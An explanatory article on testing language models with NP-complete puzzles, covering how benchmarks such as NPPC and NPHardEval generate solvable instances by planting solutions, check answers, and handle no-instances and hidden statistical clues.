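# Testing Language Models with NP-Complete Problems: Generating Solvable Instances and Checking Answers

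## What makes a problem hard to solve but easy to check?

A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that responds to text with text. People who evaluate these models need questions hard enough to distinguish one model from another and a reliable way to grade the answers. A family of puzzles called NP-complete problems meets both needs. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every puzzle in the family, but a short program can quickly check whether a proposed solution is right.

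Evaluators who use these puzzles write two programs. A generator builds a new puzzle from a random seed and a few size settings, and a checker tests whether the model's answer solves it. The method depends on answers being harder to find than to check. Computer scientists have had exact terms for this difference since the early 1970s.

### Three example problems

In that vocabulary a problem is a general type of question, and an instance is one concrete case of it.

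An instance of 3-SAT (3-satisfiability) is a list of clauses about true-or-false variables. Each clause joins three different variables with "or", and any of them may have a "not" in front. The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. One instance with four variables has the clauses (x1 or not x2 or not x3), (x2 or x3 or not x4) and (not x1 or x3 or x4). Setting x1 and x3 to true and x2 and x4 to false makes all three clauses true. Setting x1 to true and the rest to false fails because every part of the third clause is then false.

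An instance of vertex cover consists of a graph, which is a set of nodes with edges connecting some pairs of them, and a number k. The task is to decide whether k or fewer nodes can touch every edge. For example, the nodes could be street corners, the edges streets, and k the number of watchmen, each of whom can see along every street that meets his corner. If the corners are A, B, C and D and the streets are A–B, A–C, B–C and C–D, watchmen at A and C can see every street. One watchman is not enough, because A–B and C–D have no corner in common.

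In the version of the travelling salesman problem used here, an instance lists some cities, the distance between each pair, and a length limit. The question is whether some tour visits every city exactly once, returns to its start and stays within the limit. Suppose A–B and C–D are 2 apart, B–C and D–A are 3 apart, and A–C and B–D are 4 apart. Four cities allow only three different tours, with lengths 10, 12 and 14. The answer is yes if the limit is 11, because A–B–C–D–A has length 10, and no if the limit is 9.

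### From polynomial time to NP-hard

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Sorting a list takes polynomial time, but trying every possible answer to a 3-SAT instance does not, because n variables allow 2ⁿ combinations of true and false. Ten variables give 1,024 combinations. When n is 80, n² is 6,400, but 2ⁿ is about 1.2 × 10²⁴. A computer that tried a billion combinations per second would need about 38 million years to try them all.

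P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. An example is deciding whether a road map contains a route of at most 50 kilometres between two given towns, which standard shortest-path algorithms do quickly even on large maps.

A certificate is a proposed solution that a program can check quickly. For 3-SAT it is an assignment of true or false to each variable, for vertex cover a set of nodes, and for the travelling salesman problem a tour. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" instance has a certificate of at most polynomial length that a program can check in polynomial time. All three problems are in NP. The name stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "not polynomial", and refers to an imaginary machine that guesses a certificate and then checks it.

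Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and solve the instance itself. Whether every problem in NP is also in P was still an open question in late November 2026, as Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. Most computer scientists expect that some are not.

The definition of NP requires short, checkable proofs only for "yes" answers. A tour of length 10 proves that a tour within 11 exists, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every instance where no tour is within the limit. Checking every tour would settle the question, which is easy for the three possible tours of four cities but impractical for the roughly 10⁴⁶ tours of forty.

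A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it. A reduction is a polynomial-time translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, vertex cover reduces to independent set, the problem of finding a given number of nodes with no edges among them. If A and C touch every street in the example above, then no street can run between the two remaining corners, B and D. In general, a graph of n nodes has a cover of k nodes exactly when it has n − k nodes with no edges among them, so a fast algorithm for either problem would also solve the other quickly. Similarly, a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, such as 3-SAT, would yield one for every problem in NP.

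According to Johnson's *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012* (2012), Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently introduced the idea of NP-completeness in 1971, and Richard Karp's 1972 paper was the first to show how widely it applies. Cook showed that every problem in NP reduces to the satisfiability of logical formulas. In *P Versus NP*, Karp recalls then using a tree of reductions to show that 21 standard problems are NP-complete.

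A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, whether or not it belongs to NP. All NP-complete problems are therefore NP-hard, but there are other NP-hard problems. The usual example is the travelling salesman problem without a length limit, where the task is to find the shortest tour. A checker can confirm that a given tour has length 10, but there is no known quick way to confirm that no shorter tour exists.

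### Why evaluators ask for the solution

The formal versions of these problems have yes/no answers, which makes them poor test questions because a model that guesses is right about half the time if the two answers are equally common. Evaluators can instead ask for the certificate, such as the assignment, the set of nodes, or the tour.

Asking for a solution instead of a yes/no answer removes most of the luck but keeps the underlying difficulty. A program that could always answer the yes/no question for 3-SAT quickly could also find a solution quickly when one exists. It would set x1 to true and ask whether the formula can still be satisfied, switch x1 to false if not, and then do the same for x2 and the remaining variables. A formula with eighty variables would take about eighty such questions.

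Random guessing can still solve very small instances. A random guess makes any given 3-SAT clause true seven times in eight, so it satisfies a five-clause formula about half the time, but an eighty-clause formula only about once in forty thousand tries.

Asking for the solution also means that the evaluator needs no answer key. The checker tests the answer against the instance itself, so it accepts any correct solution. An instance may have many, and the four-variable formula above has ten among its sixteen possible assignments.

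### Why fixed question sets wear out

Most tests of language models are fixed lists of questions that people wrote and checked by hand. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge*, argue for a different kind of test, partly because models master such lists quickly. Once all strong models score near the top, a test can no longer distinguish them. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, the best scores rose from about 35% to 95% within three years. On SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects, they rose from 7.0% to 64.6% in eight months.

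The other reason is leakage, which happens when public test questions end up in a later model's training data. A high score may then reflect memorization. Replacing the questions regularly helps but takes continual human work. Tests that rely on human judges, such as Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers, are also expensive. Yang and colleagues put the cost at roughly $3,000 per evaluation.

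A generator can produce as many new instances as the evaluator wants, and the evaluator can make them larger as models improve. The time needed to check an answer grows only polynomially with the size of the instance, so a program can check answers to puzzles far too large for a person to check by hand. A model can still learn the general type of puzzle from a public generator, rather than the particular answers.

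### NPHardEval and NPPC

Two benchmarks set the pattern. The older one dates from December 2023, when Fan, Hua and colleagues (2023), in *NPHardEval*, put together 900 automatically generated questions. They chose nine tasks, with 100 questions each across ten levels of difficulty, and sorted the tasks by complexity class:

| Class | Tasks in *NPHardEval* |
|---|---|
| P | searching a sorted list; edit distance between two strings; shortest path |
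| NP-complete | travelling salesman with a length limit (yes/no); graph colouring with a given number of colours (yes/no); knapsack |
| NP-hard | shortest travelling salesman tour; graph colouring with no fixed number of colours; meeting scheduling |

Fan and colleagues wanted to find the hardest level of problem a model could solve. They left out problems that depend on heavy arithmetic, such as factoring large numbers, because they wanted to measure logical reasoning rather than calculation. They also planned to replace the questions every month, so that training on last month's set would help a model little.

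*NPHardEval* places knapsack among the NP-complete tasks but describes it as finding the most valuable selection of items that fits, which is an optimisation task like finding the shortest tour. Its instances are small. In the yes/no colouring task, the graphs grow from 6 nodes and 6 edges to 15 nodes and 24 edges. A conventional program can find the right answer at these sizes, so it does no harm that the NP-hard tasks lack a quick check. The lack of a check would matter if an evaluator kept enlarging the instances.

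Yang and colleagues released the Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge (NPPC) in April 2025, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2026. NPPC covers 25 problems that its designers classify as NP-complete. Twelve form the core set, including 3-SAT, vertex cover, travelling salesman, bin packing and Hamiltonian cycle, and the other thirteen are extensions.

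NPPC has two functions for each problem. The first, generate_instance, takes the size settings and returns an instance with at least one solution. The second, verify_solution, takes an instance and an answer and returns whether the answer is correct, with a reason if it is wrong. Adding a problem requires writing these two functions, a short description and a list of difficulty settings. The model receives the description, one solved example, the new instance and an instruction to reason step by step and answer in a fixed format.

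Most problems have about ten levels of difficulty. For the three example problems, the settings Yang and colleagues chose show how much more work searching can take than checking. The last two columns follow from those settings by simple counting.

| Problem | Level 1 | Level 10 | Candidates at level 10 | Work to check one candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 5 variables, 5 clauses | 80 variables, 80 clauses | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ assignments | look at 80 clauses |
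| Vertex cover | 4 nodes, cover of 2 | 40 nodes, cover of 20 | about 1.4 × 10¹¹ sets of 20 nodes | look at each edge, at most 780 |
| Travelling salesman | 5 cities | 40 cities | about 10⁴⁶ tours | add 40 distances |

The candidate counts are the number of possibilities a blind search might have to try. Good algorithms skip nearly all of them, so the counts are an upper bound on the work and don't measure how hard these instances are.

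The paper's list of problems states 3-SAT with "and" inside the clauses, where the standard definition has "or". The four-variable formula above comes from that list. With "and", the formula would have no solution, because x2 would have to be both true and false.

Yang and colleagues also explain why they used only NP-complete problems. They avoid problems in P because a model that can run code could solve them with a textbook algorithm and copy out the result, which would reveal little about its reasoning. They avoid NP-hard problems that lack a fast check because marking would become impossible as the instances grew. NP-complete problems avoid both difficulties in theory, but the argument about code is the weaker of the two. NP-completeness concerns how the work grows on the worst instances, so a particular puzzle can still be easy to solve with code. For example, a few lines of code can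 try all 32 assignments of a level-1 3-SAT formula in an instant.

Every problem in NP reduces to 3-SAT, but Yang and colleagues give two reasons for using 25 problems. Translation adds variables and clauses, and it hides structure a solver could use, such as the map behind a travelling salesman instance. They overstate the increase in size when they write that translating the travelling salesman problem takes exponentially many clauses, since a polynomial-time translation can produce only polynomially many. Their point about structure still holds. A person planning a delivery round looks at which stops are close together, and that is hard to see in a long list of true-or-false conditions.

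## How is an instance built so that it surely has a solution?

An evaluator who asks for a solution has to know in advance that one exists. If a puzzle has no solution, the checker rejects every answer, and the model's score falls for a reason unrelated to the model. The rejections don't reveal the mistake, because the checker tests one answer at a time and rejects wrong answers to solvable puzzles in the same way. Researchers at Apple ran into this problem in 2025.

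### The river-crossing dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on four puzzles that a program can enlarge step by step. The models' accuracy fell to nearly zero once the puzzles passed a certain size, and the result got wide press coverage.

One of the four puzzles was a river crossing. N actors and their N agents stand on the left bank with a boat that holds k people and cannot cross empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent is there too. The answer is a list of crossings that brings everyone to the right bank. The puzzles used k = 2 for two or three pairs and k = 3 for more.

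A three-seat boat can carry five pairs across the river, but not six. In a reply to the study, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that it had also tested six or more pairs with three seats and had counted every failure against the models. A model that correctly answered that the crossing was impossible would have scored zero. Lawsen did not report how often models gave that answer.

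The limit was well known. *LLM+AL* (2025), a paper on getting language models to reason about actions, lists variants of the puzzle that the computer scientist John McCarthy discussed in 1998, including one in which five pairs can cross with a three-seat boat "but not six". McCarthy's version has missionaries and cannibals instead of agents and actors, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank.

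Lawsen cites a proof of the limit in Efimova's *River Crossing Problems* (2018). One example has four missionaries, four cannibals and a two-seat boat. Efimova lists all 26 permitted states, each giving the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank and the position of the boat. Legal crossings connect 11 of these states to the starting state and another 11 to the finishing state, while the remaining four connect to no other state. No crossing links the two sets of 11, so the puzzle has no solution.

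The actors-and-agents puzzle is impossible wherever the cannibals' puzzle is, because a safe plan for the actors would also be safe for the cannibals. If every actor who shares a bank with an agent has their own agent there, that bank holds at least as many agents as actors. An evaluator could also have searched the actors' puzzle directly. With six pairs, each of the twelve people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements, and a program can explore them almost instantly.

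Shojaee and colleagues responded in an appendix to a later version of their paper. They wrote that the puzzle needs a four-seat boat at six or more pairs, which changes its structure and makes it less suitable for testing planning, and they restricted the analysis to fewer than six pairs. They did not call the larger puzzles unsolvable. They also argued that their main finding stood, because the models mostly failed starting at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. This is a fair point, because only the failures at six or more pairs are worthless as evidence about the models.

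Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only settings that have a solution. By their rule, a puzzle with N pairs and a boat with k seats has a solution exactly when k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. They ran each setting ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and four seats, but it had the most trouble with four or five pairs and three seats.

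The 100-pair puzzle caused so little trouble because the boat has four seats, so one pair can row another pair over, come back, and fetch the next. Partners always stay together, so nobody breaks the rule, and N pairs need 2N − 3 crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs. The solution is long but repeats one simple pattern. A generator that only increased N would have given a misleading picture of difficulty even if every puzzle had been solvable.

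*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) extends the Apple setup and avoids the original mistake by working out which combinations of pairs and seats have a solution. It finds the same limits, at most three pairs with a two-seat boat and five with a three-seat boat, and adds a four-seat boat for puzzles of up to ten pairs.

### Planting a solution in a 3-SAT formula

River crossing has only two settings, so one rule can determine whether any instance has a solution. This doesn't work for 3-SAT, because two random formulas of the same size can differ in whether they have a solution. Instead, generators usually choose a solution first and build the instance around it. This is called planting, and the chosen solution is called the planted solution.

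For 3-SAT the generator works as follows:

1. Set each variable to true or false at random. This is the hidden assignment.
2. Pick three different variables at random and put "not" in front of each with probability one half.
3. Keep the clause if the hidden assignment makes at least one of its three parts true. Otherwise throw it away.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are enough clauses, then print the clauses without the assignment.

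Suppose the hidden assignment sets x1 and x3 to true and x2 and x4 to false, and the generator draws these clauses:

| Clause drawn | Parts that the hidden assignment makes true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 or not x3 | x1 | keep |
| not x1 or not x2 or x4 | not x2 | keep |
| not x1 or x2 or not x3 | none | throw away |
| x2 or x3 or x4 | x3 | keep |
| not x1 or x3 or not x4 | x3, not x4 | keep |
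| not x1 or not x3 or not x4 | not x4 | keep |

The model receives the five remaining clauses. The hidden assignment makes each of them true, so the formula is certain to have a solution, and the generator doesn't have to search for one. This holds however many clauses the generator adds.

The planted solution need not be the only one. Each of the five clauses rules out two of the sixteen possible assignments, and in this formula no two clauses rule out the same one, so six assignments remain. One is the planted solution, and the other five all set x1 to false. A checker that compared answers with the planted solution would wrongly reject those five.

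Older generators also guarantee only that a solution exists. A C program by Motoki (2016, the year it was posted on GitHub) has a function called gen_unique_instance, but according to the comment beside it, the function guarantees only "at least 1 solution". Guaranteeing exactly one solution is much harder because it requires showing that every other assignment fails.

Planting also takes little computation. Any three variables allow eight patterns of "not", and exactly one of them makes all three parts false under the hidden assignment. The generator therefore discards one clause in eight on average, and an 80-clause formula takes about 91 draws. The work is proportional to the number of clauses, so an ordinary computer can produce formulas with a million clauses.

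In step 3, a generator could repair a failing clause by adding or removing a "not" on one of its variables, rather than throwing the clause away. The formula would still have a solution, but some kinds of clause would turn up more often than others, and such imbalances can help a solver find the hidden assignment.

### Planting in other problems

The same approach works wherever the generator is free to choose parts of an instance, such as clauses, edges or numbers. The generator first picks a solution, then chooses only parts compatible with it.

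| Problem | Hidden solution | How the generator builds the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover | k random nodes | draws random edges and keeps those with at least one end among the k nodes |
| Clique (k nodes that are all joined to each other) | k random nodes | joins every pair of them, then adds random edges elsewhere |
| Hamiltonian cycle (a closed route through every node once) | a random order of the nodes | joins each node to the next and the last to the first, then adds random edges |
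| 3-colouring (three colours, with no edge between nodes of the same colour) | a random colour for each node | draws random edges and keeps those that join different colours |
| Subset sum (some of the listed numbers add up to a target) | a random selection of the numbers | adds up the selection and announces the total as the target |
| Exact cover by 3-sets (some of the listed triples contain every element exactly once) | a random division of the elements into triples | lists these triples together with random others |

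In subset sum, for instance, the generator might draw 14, 23, 31, 42 and 57 and secretly select 14, 31 and 57. The model then has to find numbers from the list that add up to their sum, 102. In exact cover, the generator might divide the elements 1 to 6 into {1, 4, 5} and {2, 3, 6} and add {1, 2, 3} and {3, 4, 6} as decoys. The generator then has to shuffle the four sets, or the model could solve the problem by picking the first two.

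The first two problems in the table are closely related, because the nodes outside a vertex cover form an independent set. Those nodes become a clique if a program removes every edge of the graph and joins every pair of nodes that had no edge between them. One planting program can therefore generate instances of all three problems.

The same method works for equations. In one NPPC problem, the model must find positive whole numbers x and y that satisfy ax² + by = c for given whole numbers a, b and c. The generator can choose a = 3, b = 5, x = 4 and y = 7, then compute c = 83. The model receives only 3x² + 5y = 83. Here too, there happens to be a second solution, x = 1 and y = 16.

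Planting can fail if the size settings and the hidden solution are incompatible. At the easiest level of 3-colouring, NPPC's settings are 5 nodes and 8 edges. If the hidden colouring gives the three colours to two, two and one nodes, exactly 8 pairs of nodes have different colours, and the generator must use all of them as edges. If it gives them to three, one and one nodes, only 7 pairs qualify, and a generator that kept drawing until it had 8 edges would never stop. The generator has to choose a balanced colouring or start again.

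If the generator drew the 8 edges without a hidden colouring, two-thirds of the puzzles would have no solution. Five nodes have 10 possible edges, so the generator leaves out two. If those two share a node, the other four nodes are all joined to one another and need four colours. This happens for 30 of the 45 possible pairs of missing edges.

### Hiding a tour

In the travelling salesman problem, any order of the cities is a tour, so the generator must guarantee that at least one tour is within the length limit. The simplest method is to draw the distances at random, pick a random order of the cities, and set the limit to the length of that tour.

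Setting the limit to the length of a random tour guarantees a solution but often makes the puzzle trivial, because a random tour is usually a poor one. If four cities have possible tours of length 10, 12 and 14, the generator would set the limit at 14 one time in three, and then every tour would pass. On larger maps, any other tour has about an even chance of being at least as short as the random one, so a model that listed the cities in the order of the question would pass about half the time.

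One remedy is to make the hidden tour short. Suppose the generator draws the 40 legs of the hidden tour from 1 to 10 and all other distances from 1 to 100. The hidden tour is then about 220 long, while a random tour is nearly 2,000. However, the short legs stand out, and a solver may find the tour simply by following them.

Another remedy is to look for a good tour after drawing the distances. *Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) generates instances of ten optimisation problems, each built around a known valid solution. Because that solution may be far from the best, a separate program then looks for a better one. For the travelling salesman problem, the program builds several tours by always moving to the nearest unvisited city, then improves each tour by removing two legs and reconnecting the pieces the other way round whenever that shortens the tour.

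In the four-city example, the tour A–C–B–D–A has length 14. Replacing A–C and B–D with A–B and C–D gives A–B–C–D–A, which has length 10. Li and colleagues score the model's tour against the length their program finds. An evaluator could also use that length as the limit, since at least one tour is known to meet it. The program does not prove that no shorter tour exists, so this limit may be longer than the shortest tour.

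Operations researchers have also built instances whose shortest tour they knew exactly. Arthur and Frendewey published a generator of this kind in 1988, and Pilcher and Rardin developed another. A simple construction shows how such a guarantee is possible. Give each city i a number uᵢ, hide a tour, and set the distance between cities i and j to

d(i, j) = uᵢ + uⱼ + sᵢⱼ,

where the surcharge sᵢⱼ is zero for legs of the hidden tour and zero or more for all other pairs. Every tour has two legs at each city, so its length is twice the sum of all the city numbers plus its surcharges. The hidden tour has no surcharges, so no tour can be shorter.

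For example, an evaluator can give cities A, B, C and D the numbers 1, 2, 1 and 3 and hide the tour A–B–C–D–A. Each distance starts as the sum of the two cities' numbers, so the tour's legs are 3, 3, 4 and 4. Their total is 14, twice the sum of the four numbers. The evaluator then adds 2 to the distance A–C and 1 to B–D, making them 4 and 6. Both other tours use both of these legs, so each has length 17. With a limit of 14, only the hidden tour passes.

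### What NPPC promises

Yang and colleagues say NPPC's generator guarantees that every instance has a solution, but their paper leaves the steps to the project's code. For 3-SAT and vertex cover, the planting procedures above need little more than the size settings.

For the travelling salesman problem, the settings are the number of cities and the limit on tour length. The limit is 100 for puzzles with 5 to 15 cities, 200 for 17 to 30 cities, and 300 for 40. Because the limit is set in advance, the generator has to fit the distances to it instead of deriving it from the length of a hidden tour. With 40 cities, it could split 300 into forty whole numbers and use them as the legs of a hidden tour, which would average 7.5 each. With 5 cities and a limit of 100, the legs would average 20.

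NPPC also needs a known solution because each prompt includes a solved example. A planting generator already has one, while any other generator would have to search for it.

Promising a solution can also influence how a model behaves. Yang and colleagues quote a failed attempt by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to find a short string that contains every string in a given list. After a long search, the model wrote that, according to the problem statement, a solution existed, and then it guessed. If some puzzles in the test had no solution, the model would have had to decide whether to keep looking.

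### Letting a solver label the instance

The alternative is to generate the instance first and then use a solver, a conventional program that searches for solutions, to find out whether it has one. *MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this way. Its generator takes one of 39 problem types, picks size settings from a given range, and translates the puzzle into constraints for the solver, which either finds a solution or establishes that there is none. The generator then stores the puzzle in plain English with the solver's result, a solution if there is one, and the time the solver took.

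Pati and colleagues deliberately keep puzzles that have no solution, called no-instances. The model must either give a solution or report that none exists. Of the 329 puzzles in the main set, 228 (69.3%) have a solution, as do 206 of the 266 (77.4%) in an easier set. These proportions result from the ranges of settings, and Pati and colleagues did not aim for them.

Including instances with no solution lets a model score by guessing. A model that always answered "no solution" would get 30.7% of the main set right, so evaluators have to compare scores on the set with that baseline. These instances are also harder to check. The checker can test a proposed solution against the constraints, but it can only compare a claim that no solution exists with the solver's result. If the solver or the translation into constraints has a bug, the checker can mark correct answers wrong, much as happened in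 the river-crossing study.

The problem in that study was that nobody had labelled the unsolvable puzzles. If Shojaee and colleagues had known which puzzles were impossible and told the models they could answer "impossible", the puzzles with six pairs would have been a reasonable test of whether a model notices that a puzzle has no solution.

A solver also helps with puzzles that leave nothing for the generator to vary. The n-queens problem, for example, asks for a way to place n chess queens on an n × n board so that none attacks another. The number n determines the whole puzzle, so there are no clauses or edges to build around a hidden solution. Pati and colleagues can vary such puzzles by fixing part of the answer in advance, using values from a solution the solver found. The puzzle then keeps at least that solution, whereas queens placed at random might make it impossible.

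Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) use solvers for the constraint puzzles among the 44 tasks in *BeyondBench*. Their program tries to find every solution to a puzzle, discards the puzzle if there are none, and accepts a model's answer if it is among the solutions found. They say this guarantees that each puzzle is well posed and that the scoring treats all correct answers alike.

Finding every solution is practical only for small puzzles. BeyondBench's satisfiability formulas have 3 to 8 variables and 5 to 20 clauses. Eight variables allow only 256 assignments, which a program can list at once. A random formula with 80 variables and 80 clauses, the size of NPPC's hardest level, has about 3 × 10¹⁹ solutions on average, too many for any program to list. The list is also unnecessary for satisfiability, because checking an answer against the clauses gives the same result with very little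 computation. A full list is useful when the evaluator wants to know that a puzzle has exactly one solution, as people expect of a Sudoku.

### Cost, size and puzzles without a solution

Planting takes almost no computation per instance, whatever the size. A solver's running time depends on the instance and can grow exponentially in the worst case. A solver that stops at the first solution can handle much larger puzzles than those in BeyondBench, but some instances will always be too hard for it. The evaluator then has no label and must usually drop the instance, so a solver-labelled set contains only puzzles that a conventional program could solve. A planted set doesn't have this limit because the generator never has to solve the puzzles.

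The solver's running time also gives the evaluator a direct, if rough, measure of how hard each instance is for conventional methods, and Pati and colleagues record it for every puzzle. Planting a solution doesn't provide this measure, so an evaluator who wants it has to run a solver on the planted instances anyway.

Labelling with a solver also means that the solvable puzzles are ordinary random instances that happen to have a solution. A planting generator favours instances with many solutions. It is more likely to produce a formula with a thousand solutions than one with a single solution, because the first can arise from any of a thousand hidden assignments. This bias can affect how hard the puzzles are.

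Solvers have their clearest advantage with no-instances, which planting in its usual form cannot produce because every planted puzzle has a solution. A generator can, however, plant a contradiction. For 3-SAT it can pick three variables and include a clause for each of the eight ways to negate them. Every assignment makes one of those clauses false, so the formula has no solution, whatever other clauses it contains. For 3-colouring it can include four nodes that are all joined to each other. For the travelling salesman problem it can use the construction with city numbers and set the limit just below the known shortest length. In the example above, the city numbers prove that no tour fits within a limit of 13.

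These no-instances all have a short proof that no solution exists, because the generator started from that proof. A model or solver that looks for four mutually joined nodes will immediately find that the 3-colouring puzzles have no solution. Most computer scientists expect every NP-complete problem to have some no-instances without short proofs, which a generator that plants proofs can never produce. A solver can label such instances if they are small enough for it to finish. Where a planted contradiction would be too obvious and a solver too slow, evaluators have little choice but to use only solvable instances.

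## Does hiding a solution make the instance easier?

Hiding a solution usually makes the instance easier if the generator does it in the simplest way. A planted 3-SAT formula contains only clauses that the hidden assignment makes true, which leaves a statistical clue to the assignment. A solver that uses the clue can find a solution much faster than in a random formula of the same size. Planted vertex cover instances contain a similar clue. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists and physicists have designed generators that remove the clue or make it misleading, with mixed success.

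### Counting signs in 3-SAT

A literal is a variable or its negation, such as x2 or "not x2". Planting allows seven patterns of "not" for any three variables. Under the hidden assignment, three of these patterns have one true literal, three have two, and one has three. In total, 3 + 6 + 3 = 12 of the 21 literals are true, so a literal in the finished formula agrees with the hidden assignment with probability 4/7 (about 57%). Jia, Moore and Strain (2005), in *Generating Hard Satisfiable Formulas by Hiding Solutions Deceptively*, attribute the ease of solving simply planted formulas to this imbalance.

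A solver can exploit the imbalance with a majority vote. It counts how often each variable appears with and without "not" and sets the variable to the value that makes more of its literals true. Suppose the clause-to-variable ratio is 4.27, about where random 3-SAT formulas stop having solutions. Each variable then appears about 12.8 times on average, with about 7.3 of these literals agreeing with the hidden value and 5.5 disagreeing. The average lead is 1.8, but chance typically shifts it up or down by about 3.6, so the vote sets about 70% of variables correctly, compared with 50% for coin flips.

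The lead grows in proportion to the number of appearances and the chance variation only with its square root, so the vote improves as clauses are added:

| Clause-to-variable ratio | Average appearances per variable | Variables the vote sets correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 59% |
| 4.27 | 12.8 | 70% |
| 10 | 30 | 78% |
| 20 | 60 | 87% |
| 50 | 150 | 96% |
| 100 | 300 | 99% |

*Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry* (Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) states that a majority vote solves simply planted formulas in linear time. The vote alone does this only at high ratios of clauses to variables. At a ratio of 4.27, it gets three variables in ten wrong but gives a search program a very good starting point. NPPC's 3-SAT formulas have one clause per variable, and at that ratio the vote is only slightly better than guessing.

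Some solvers use the clue without counting anything. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment, picks a clause that is still false, and changes one of its variables, sometimes at random and sometimes by choosing the change that makes the fewest true clauses false. In a simply planted formula, a random assignment makes 87.5% of the clauses true on average, while an assignment that agrees with the hidden one on 70% of the variables makes 90.6% true. A solver that tries to make more clauses true therefore tends to move towards the hidden assignment.

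### Counting edges in vertex cover

In vertex cover, the number of edges at each node is a clue to the hidden cover. At NPPC's hardest level, a graph has 40 nodes and a cover of 20. Suppose the generator hides a set of 20 nodes and includes each permitted edge with probability p. A node in the hidden cover may have an edge to any of the other 39 nodes, so it has 39p edges on average. A node outside the cover may have edges only to the 20 cover nodes, so it has 20p on average.

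If p is one half, cover nodes have 19.5 edges on average and the others have 10. A solver that takes the 20 nodes with the most edges will find about 19 of the 20 hidden cover nodes. If p is 0.1, the averages are 3.9 and 2, and the same rule finds about 14.

Yang and colleagues leave it to NPPC's code to draw the edges, so their paper doesn't show how strong the clue is in their graphs. But the size settings mean there is nearly always some clue. From level 5 upwards, the cover is exactly half of the nodes. Every edge has at least one end in the cover and at most one outside it, so cover nodes have at least as many edges on average as the others, and more if any edge joins two cover nodes. At levels 2 to 4, the cover is less than half of the nodes, so the difference is larger.

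A generator could remove the clue at these sizes only by leaving out every edge between two cover nodes. All edges would then run between the two halves of the graph, and vertex cover can be solved in polynomial time on such graphs. With a larger cover, the generator can remove the clue and still keep some edges inside the cover. If the cover has 30 of the 40 nodes, for example, making edges inside the cover 20/29 as likely as edges that leave it gives every node the same expected number of edges.

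Each NPPC prompt includes a solved example, so anyone can measure the clue in the graphs by collecting many prompts and comparing the nodes in the printed covers with the other nodes.

Language models also look for well-connected nodes. In one failed attempt quoted by Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 identified node 8 as a possible "hub" because it appeared in many edges, and repeatedly concluded that it belonged in the cover. Choosing such nodes is sensible whether or not the graph has a planted solution, but the model kept repeating this step instead of continuing.

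### Hiding an assignment and its opposite

In 2004, *Hiding Satisfying Assignments*, by Achlioptas, Jia and Moore, proposed cancelling the clue in 3-SAT by hiding a random assignment together with its complement, which gives every variable the opposite value. The generator keeps a clause only if both assignments make it true, which rules out clauses whose literals are all true or all false. Six patterns remain, three with one true literal and three with two, so on average half of the literals agree with each hidden assignment, and a majority vote does no better than guessing.

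Achlioptas and colleagues tried four solvers on formulas with one planted solution, formulas with a planted pair of solutions, and random formulas with no planted solution. Two of the solvers, zChaff and Satz, are complete, so they can also prove that no solution exists. They set one variable at a time, work out the consequences, and go back to an earlier choice when they reach a contradiction.

They ran zChaff on formulas with 1,000 to 3,000 variables and ratios from 20 to 60. It needed between a hundred and a hundred thousand times fewer branching decisions for simply planted formulas than for random ones, which have no solution at these ratios. Formulas with a hidden pair were almost as hard as random ones. All three kinds were about equally hard for Satz, because it always tries "false" before "true" and so never uses the clue.

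The other two solvers can find solutions but cannot prove that none exist. Survey Propagation passes messages between clauses and variables about which values the clauses need. With 10,000 variables, it solved simply planted formulas up to a ratio of about 5.6 and formulas with a hidden pair up to about 4.8. For WalkSAT, formulas with a hidden pair were exactly as hard as random ones at ratios where random ones have solutions, and near 4.2 it failed to solve them in a hundred million steps. It solved them easily when the researchers started it from an assignment that already agreed with one of the pair on 75% of the variables.

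The improvement is limited, since WalkSAT's median running time still grew only polynomially for all three kinds of formula at a ratio of 4.25, with 100 to 2,000 variables. Jia and colleagues explain that after a few variables happen to match one of the two hidden assignments, their neighbours begin to match it too. The clues to each assignment cancel only while the search is halfway between the two.

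### Making the clue vanish, or mislead

Jia and colleagues hide a single assignment but change how often each kind of clause appears. They weight each clause by q^t, where t is the number of its literals that the hidden assignment makes true and q is below 1, so clauses with more true literals become rarer. Setting q to 1 gives simple planting.

Counting true and false literals gives the right value of q. Each of the three patterns with one true literal has weight q, each of the three with two has weight q², and the one with three has weight q³.

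- Weight of true literals: 3q + 6q² + 3q³
- Weight of false literals: 6q + 3q²

The clue vanishes when the two are equal. Dividing both by 3q gives 1 + 2q + q² = 2 + q, or

q² + q = 1,

so q = (√5 − 1)/2, about 0.618. At this value, 57% of clauses have one true literal, 35% have two and 7% have three, which averages 1.5 out of 3. Jia and colleagues call these formulas balanced.

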